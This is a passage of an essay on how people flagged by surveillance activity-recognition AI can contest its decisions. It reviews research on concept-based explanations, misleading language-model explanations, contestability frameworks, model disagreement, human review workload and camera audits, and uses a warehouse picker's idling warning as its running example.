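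The most useful evidence on built-in explanations comes from factory inspection. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025) built a model that finds product defects through named concepts, such as "hole" or "uneven tone" for a hazelnut. They compared it with two systems that describe defects in sentences. In an online study, 32 people gave 582 responses. For each response, they saw a picture with a system's verdict and explanation, and said whether the verdict looked right and whether the explanation helped. An explanation counted as effective if the person found it at least partly helpful and judged the verdict correctly, and as misleading if the person found it helpful but judged the verdict wrongly.

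| Explanation | Effective | Misleading | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts, built in | 73.5% | 3.1% | 23.5% |
| Sentences from Anomaly-OV | 60.7% | 11.7% | 27.6% |
| Sentences from AnomalyGPT | 33.2% | 18.4% | 48.4% |

People rated Anomaly-OV's sentences fully helpful slightly more often than the concepts (59.2% against 55.6%), but the sentences misled them almost four times as often. Asking people which explanation method they prefer is therefore a poor way to choose one.

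The comparison has weaknesses. A system that makes fewer mistakes also has fewer chances to mislead people, and the percentages do not separate this effect from that of the explanations. No group judged the pictures without an explanation, so the study shows which explanation was best but not whether any of them was better than looking at the picture alone. The task also differs from judging human activity, because a hole in a hazelnut is a defect regardless of intent, while the meaning of a person's action can depend on what they intended.

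### When explanations make things worse

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), however, cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI system more often whether or not it was right. Pushing people to think before they accepted an answer reduced this effect but did not make them better at deciding when to rely on the system. The paper also cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations seldom improve decisions people make with AI because they don't help people verify the AI's answer.

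Fluent text seems to be the riskiest kind of explanation. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2025) examined explanations that language models wrote for activity labels based on household sensor data. Some made a convincing case for labels that were wrong. One supported a wrong label of taking medication by noting that the person was in the dining room, where people often take it. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested systems that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers. When the researchers removed the colour from the pictures, the explanations still mentioned green and yellow.

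These findings seem to contradict the cooking experiment, where bad explanations made people trust the system less. That was probably because the mismatched explanations pointed to irrelevant parts of the video and so looked wrong. An explanation is dangerous when it is false but plausible. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) reports earlier work in which people without expert knowledge tended to miss errors in explanations and believed the system anyway.

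*Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) comes closest to the label "fleeing", because its software infers people's intentions from movement. Participants used the software to predict where a ship was heading. A counterfactual explanation made them less likely to follow the software when it was wrong, but also when it was right. In another task, participants decided whether to send the Coast Guard to intercept a ship, much as an officer decides whether to send a patrol. In that task, explanations made no significant difference to how often they followed a wrong prediction.

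Across these studies, explanations helped most when people could check them against the material they were judging. A supervisor who reads "Hands empty" can go back to the clip and look for a scanner, but one who reads "The worker does not appear to be engaged in her duties" has nothing specific to look for. No single experiment compared these two kinds of explanation on surveillance video, so this is an inference from quite different tasks.

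### Studies of the person under judgment

Nobody seems to have tested whether people flagged by activity recognition write better challenges, or win more of them, when they receive an explanation. State and colleagues had lawyers assess credit explanations in place of customers.

The closest experiment, *I think you need help! Here's why* (2024), tested software that read people's faces to decide when to offer them a hint. The software was imperfect, and explanations improved people's understanding of what triggered a hint and their control over it. So people can learn from an explanation how a system reads their body. But they learned how to get a better reaction next time, whereas the picker wants to overturn a judgment about something that has already happened. A worker who learned from an explanation how to satisfy the idling detector might start fidgeting with her scanner during stoppages.

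### An error somewhere nearby

Three papers from 2026 ask what a person needs in order to overturn a decision. The most technical is by Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They separate what the data justify from what the system does:

> Justified by the data: decide against the person if p(x) > τ
>
> Actual decision: decide against the person if p̂(x̃) > τ

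Here x stands for the true facts the system is meant to use, such as whether the picker's hands were empty, and x̃ for the system's record of those facts. The true probability that she was idling given x is p(x), and the model's estimate of it is p̂. The threshold is τ.

A decision can therefore be wrong because the estimate is bad or because the recorded facts are false. Even a decision justified by the data can be wrong about the person if the data leave out something important. The picker's case could involve all three errors: a badly trained model, a scanner the software failed to detect, and a conveyor missing from the data.

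Freiesleben and colleagues then examine counterfactuals and two other common methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around the case. Anchors gives a rule under which the model almost always produces the same result for nearby cases. People can combine these explanations with ordinary intuitions, for instance that similar people should get similar treatment. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when an explanation conflicts with an intuition, even a correct one, this shows only that the model errs somewhere near the case, so the decision itself may be right.

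Their counterexample also applies to a warehouse. Suppose the true probability that someone is idling equals a score x between 0 and 1, and the employer wants an alert whenever that probability is above 0.5. A faulty model estimates the probability as 2x when x is at most 0.5 and as 2 − 2x when x is higher. A picker with a score of 0.74 gets an estimate of 0.52 and an alert. A colleague with a score of 0.77 gets an estimate of 0.46 and no alert. The picker can show that the model treated two people with almost identical scores differently, and she is right that it is faulty. But both were probably idling, so the model's mistake was failing to flag the colleague.

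In place of explanations, they propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker who takes his own standards seriously:

- *Model disagreement.* Other models, built in the same way and equally well supported, reach a different result for this person.
- *Wrong inputs.* The system recorded something false, and the correct value would have changed the result.
- *Overruling evidence.* Relevant facts that the system never used would change the result. A student accused of cheating might produce her drafts.

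They also prove that, with ideal models, using more evidence does not make decisions wrong more often on average. This is the principle behind admitting the repair log. They concede that usually no model can weigh such extra evidence, so the person has to argue that it matters and the two sides end up negotiating.

The framework assumes that the decision-maker wants to be right. A bank gains from finding customers who will repay, but an employer who wants to get rid of the picker may be content with a false alert. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such adversarial cases to future work. They also suggest that the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to all this evidence. That looks optimistic after the CJEU declined to let CK recalculate her credit score.

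### Enough for a review, or enough to win?

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use a lower standard, under which information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, though overturning the decision takes more. This removes much of the apparent conflict with Freiesleben and colleagues, since a fault near the picker's case can't decide it but may be a good reason to look at it again. A review might be all she needs, provided the reviewer checks the repair log.

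Even by the lower standard, Huang and Grote are pessimistic about counterfactuals. They work through several kinds of error:

- Discrimination is where a counterfactual is strongest. "If you had been white, you would have got an interview" may be enough on its own. Other cases need more. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for service jobs on the strength of personality tests, and would also have had to show that his illness explained his result and had little to do with the work.
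- A general pattern may not fit the individual. In an invented case, software predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan because vegans often lack iron, but he has an inherited blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much. The explanation helps only if he knows enough medicine to see the mistake.
- For a clerical error, such as an outdated debt on a mortgage application, the counterfactual reveals the mistake only if it happens to mention the debt. Showing the applicant her record would be simpler.

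The picker's case resembles the vegan's. The software learned that people who stand still are usually not working, but that pattern did not hold for her because her conveyor had stopped. She is better placed than he is, since noticing a stopped belt takes no expertise.

Employers can choose to report only the counterfactual that suits them, which philosophers call explanation hacking. Disclosing everything would not easily solve this, because the number of combinations of attributes grows quickly. A model might treat neither women nor Black applicants differently as a group and still reject Black women, so anyone checking for discrimination has to test combinations too.

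Huang and Grote therefore want people to question the model repeatedly, choosing their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the field and earlier disputes. They compare the case worker to a doctor, who knows which questions to ask about a headache even though the patient knows her own life better. They would limit the number of questions, because unlimited access could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data.

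This suits the picker well because she could ask about both her hands and the stopped belt. If the answer is that the software can't take the belt into account, she has learned the most useful fact about it, since her employer would find it hard to defend an assessment of warehouse work made without checking whether there was any work to do.

This analysis assumes a fully automated decision. If a supervisor has watched the clip, the person contesting the decision also has to find out how the supervisor interpreted the alert, and she can't learn that by querying the model.

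### Reasons instead of mechanisms

Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that lawyers should ask for the reasons that can support a decision, and have mistakenly asked how it came about. A judge has to set out the facts, the rules and the steps connecting them, but nobody expects her to disclose which neurons fired while she deliberated. When she relies on an expert, she can't merely write that the expert decided. Górski would hold a bank that uses a credit-scoring system to the same standard.

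He calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", meaning that they formally satisfy the law but give people nothing to act on. He cites experiments in which lawyers did not know what to do with the output of standard explanation methods, including Grad-CAM. They were used to arguments and evidence, but the software gave them text with highlighted passages.

Requiring her employer to give reasons helps the picker. To justify the warning, he would have to write something like "you had work to do, you could have done it, and you did not." She could not have done it, and he might notice this while writing. Someone can produce a complete heat map or list of weights without asking whether she could have worked.

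But a justification can be just as misleading as any other fluent text. Górski suggests that language models could one day draft justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. Without a firm link to the real decision, that would produce large numbers of the plausible sentences that misled people in the experiments. A person who writes the reasons afterwards can also invent better ones than he had at the time. If the supervisor clicked "confirm" after four seconds, a carefully reasoned letter would hide that. The picker needs the employer's reasons to know what to argue against, and a faithful account of the software to know whether the decision was really based on them.

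### The best reply for built-in explanations

Freiesleben and colleagues tested counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, all of which describe a model using only its inputs and outputs. They expect their conclusion to hold for other methods, but a concept bottleneck model differs from the three they tested in a way that matters for video.

In credit scoring, an input such as the applicant's income may be false. The input to a video model is millions of pixels, which are usually correct because the camera recorded what was there. If an ordinary neural network mistakes a black scanner against black gloves for an empty hand, the picker has no false input to point to, because the mistake is somewhere inside the network and no record contains it. A concept model records the mistake as "hands empty: 0.8", which she can check and correct, so the built-in explanation creates the evidence that Freiesleben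 and colleagues say can overturn a decision.

Some experimental evidence supports correcting concepts. When Stropeni and colleagues replaced wrong concept values with the right ones, the model detected defects better for most products, and almost perfectly once they had corrected a majority of the concepts. A supervisor could make these corrections in seconds, without retraining the model.

Corrections made the results worse for two products, transistors and toothbrushes. Both had only a few concepts, so each corrected value had too much influence on the result. The hypothetical idling model has only three concepts, so its supplier would have to test whether corrections improve its results. An employer who bought a model with a short, easily understood list of concepts might find that corrections are unreliable.

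The strongest objection is that all this works only for what is on the list, which in the picker's case leaves out the conveyor. A built-in explanation is therefore good evidence of what the software recorded as happening, but it doesn't reliably show whether the software was tracking the right things. A careful reader can at least see from the list what is missing.

### Fact, meaning and consequence

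Explanations are most useful when the software has misread a physical fact. If it placed the runner's arm wrongly or missed the picker's scanner, a faithful explanation can direct somebody to the right second of the clip. In many cases, though, the clip alone would be enough, and the explanation only saves time.

When the dispute is about what an action meant, an explanation helps indirectly. If it shows that the software relied only on speed, the runner can produce his ticket and argue that speed proves nothing on a station forecourt. *Who Did What to Whom and Where Is It Grounded?* (2026), which labels who acts and who is affected in surveillance clips, warns that its labels "do not establish intent, blame, danger, or legal responsibility".

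Explaining a label doesn't help people judge whether the consequence was fair. Even a perfect account of how the software recognised that someone stood still for eleven minutes doesn't settle whether a first offence deserves a written warning. Information about bias may help a little. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations accompanied by a statement of how biased they were. The statements led to fairer decisions. But a random number generator had produced the bias figures, so the study shows how people react to a warning about bias, not whether a real system could give an accurate one. Treating groups equally also doesn't guarantee a fitting punishment. If an employer warned everyone who stood for eleven minutes beside a broken machine, the warnings would be unfair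 even though all the workers were treated the same.

### A camera system that people can contest

Drivers in Amsterdam have a practical way to challenge parking fines. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how cars with cameras drive through the city and read number plates. If a driver has not paid within five minutes of the scan, a human inspector uses four photographs to check whether the software read the plate correctly and whether there is an innocent reason for the car to be there, such as unloading or waiting at a traffic light. If the inspector is unsure, a colleague goes to look in person. Drivers who are fined can see the photographs on a website, with bystanders and other plates blurred, and have six weeks to appeal. An independent service will object for them free of charge.

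None of this requires an explanation of the neural network. The inspector has instructions to establish why a car is stationary as well as that it is, and somebody can go and check while the car is still there. The driver receives the photographs without having to request them. Parking is much simpler to judge than fighting or idling, and the procedure shows that a city can afford such safeguards, not that they catch most errors. The picker's warehouse has nothing comparable, although the supervisor is closer to the conveyor than the scooter is to most parked cars.

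Alfrink and colleagues made a video of an imagined camera car designed to be contestable, then interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants about it. They wanted people to be able to contest the system throughout its life, including before it makes any decision. The interviews revealed practical obstacles. Residents who take part in consultations may not represent other residents, new channels need to connect with existing democratic ones, and the city needs more skilled staff.

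Another design updates the software using people's corrections. In the surveillance system described in *Beyond the Interface* (2026), users receive an alert with a clip and mark whether the alert was right. This could reduce repeated errors, such as alerts about the same jammed belt. But only those authorised to watch the site can give feedback, and the person in the clip has no say. Nourani and colleagues warn that users who distrust a system for bad reasons may give it false corrections and make it worse.

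### The clip, the threshold and the error rate

Correcting a concept, running another model and editing the scene all require the recording. Police and employers could save a few minutes of video for each alert that leads to action, then delete it once the time for a challenge has passed. This would preserve the evidence and intrude less than keeping all footage.

The score and threshold show how close the case was. A picker whose probability was 0.81 against a threshold of 0.8 has a better argument than one who scored 0.99, though a high score can still be wrong. The threshold is also open to criticism. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that setting it means deciding how many false accusations to accept, which is an ethical choice. An employer who lowers it should be able to explain why.

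Error rates show how strong the evidence from an alert is. In the earlier example of the square, fewer than two alerts in a hundred were correct, so an alert there should count for very little without other evidence. A recent error rate from the same camera can show that an alert needs support, which is enough to meet Huang and Grote's lower standard, although it can't show that the particular alert was false.

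### Asking other models

Disagreement between models is the least familiar ground for challenging a judgment and the easiest to quantify. Suppose the supplier trains 20 versions of the idling model on the same videos, changing only arbitrary settings such as the random starting values, and all 20 do about equally well in tests. Thirteen label the picker's clip as idle, and seven don't. Either seven or thirteen versions must be wrong about the clip, depending on whether the video justifies the label. The employer uses one of the 20 and has no reason to think it better than the rest, so the chance that it is wrong is at least seven in 20, or 35%.

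Freiesleben and colleagues prove this for the general case. They add that small sets of models tend to understate the disagreement, and that the supplier should draw the models at random, without looking at the complainant's data, so that it can't pick ones that agree. The calculation assumes that the system recorded the facts correctly.

A supervisor who learned that a third of equally good models gave a different label should hesitate to sign a warning. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because all 20 versions were trained on the same videos and have no access to a timetable, so they may all label a late passenger as fleeing. Disagreement between models therefore works best as a ground for contesting labels on blurred or borderline footage, and worst for mistakes about what an action means. Training 20 models costs money, but the supplier could do it once and run the stored versions on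 disputed clips. The method remains a proposal, and nobody seems to have used it to overturn an activity label.

People could also use the same clip to test how changed inputs affect the decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that people should have a right to run such tests before any lawsuit and to use the results as evidence in an appeal. They would see only the outcomes, so the supplier could keep the model secret. The paper uses credit, jobs and housing as examples. Testing an ordinary video model this way would mean convincingly editing a scanner into the picker's hand, whereas a concept model needs only a different number. This is another practical advantage of built-in explanations.

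### A reviewer who has time, and a burden of proof

A right to human review does little good if the reviewer has too many alerts to check. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested surveillance detectors built from standard components, many of them on footage from a dataset they had not trained on. At the threshold that caught 90% of abnormal frames, the median was about 31,931 false alarms per hour. The test used ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, so the detectors were flagging most frames. A real product would merge neighbouring frames into one alert and tune each camera, as the French operators did, so control rooms face far fewer false alarms. But the result shows that the supplier's choice of threshold determines the reviewer's workload before anyone writes a policy on careful review.

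The reviewer also needs permission to disagree and access to facts outside the video. Being able to check a repair log or make a phone call will help a supervisor more than extra time will. When someone challenges an alert, the reviewer should not be the person who confirmed it, because overturning it would mean admitting their own mistake.

Huang and Grote observe that contesting a decision normally leaves the individual to find the error, while developers have to show that the system is reliable in general. This works badly for camera systems, because the employer or the police hold the clip, the logs and the settings. Suppose 40 of every 100 warnings for idling are wrong, and the employer has deleted all the clips. If workers must prove their innocence, most of the 40 wrong warnings will stand. Requiring the employer to prove each warning was correct would also overturn many of the 60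 correct ones. The second result is fairer, since the employer could have avoided it by keeping the clips and asking each worker about the warning. Uber lost a case in Amsterdam largely because it could not show what its reviewers had done.

Some lazy workers will escape a warning, and an employer may object to this. But the software was supposed to save the employer the work of checking, and if nobody checked, it is reasonable for the employer to bear some of the consequences.

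### Help from others

Case workers, unions and free objection services meet the same need, because few people know which question to ask about a system they have encountered only once. Someone who has handled 50 idling warnings would ask about the conveyor on the first call. She would also notice if 30 of the warnings came from one camera, a pattern no individual picker can see.

An outside audit can also find patterns, but it does not reopen anyone's case. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) uses an experiment to test the prediction that applicants value an independent bias audit less than human involvement, a right of appeal or the chance to opt out. It also tests the prediction that they value an appeal more when a human is already involved. The reasoning is that people care about having a say in their own case.

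*Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes the most detailed audit proposal for street cameras, by Yusaku Fujii of Gunma University in Japan. Under the proposal, before any result leaves the city's AI system, the operator declares which cameras it used, for what period and for what purpose. An independent recorder checks the declaration against the rules, without seeing the footage, and enters it in a ledger that is hard to tamper with. Inspectors then make unannounced visits and compare the declarations with what the operator released. An operator who claimed to be looking for a missing child but was doing something else would face penalties.

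Fujii wants the expected penalty for cheating to exceed the benefit. If inspectors check one release in 50 and an abuse is worth €1,000 to the operator, the penalty has to be above €50,000. He gives no fixed figures and would adjust them with experience. He has tested cameras on streetlights in an area with 2,218 households, and residents were mostly positive. The experiment did not measure whether people changed their behaviour, which is part of his test of acceptance.

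Zorz's audits target operators who misuse the system, so an honest officer who acts on a false alert would pass. He also notes that the recorder would enforce discriminatory rules if a city adopted them, and that an operator who bypassed the firewall would leave no entry. The ledger would still be very useful to the runner if it covered alerts to patrols, because it could give him the same proof as the French register of alerts, but from a source the police do not control.
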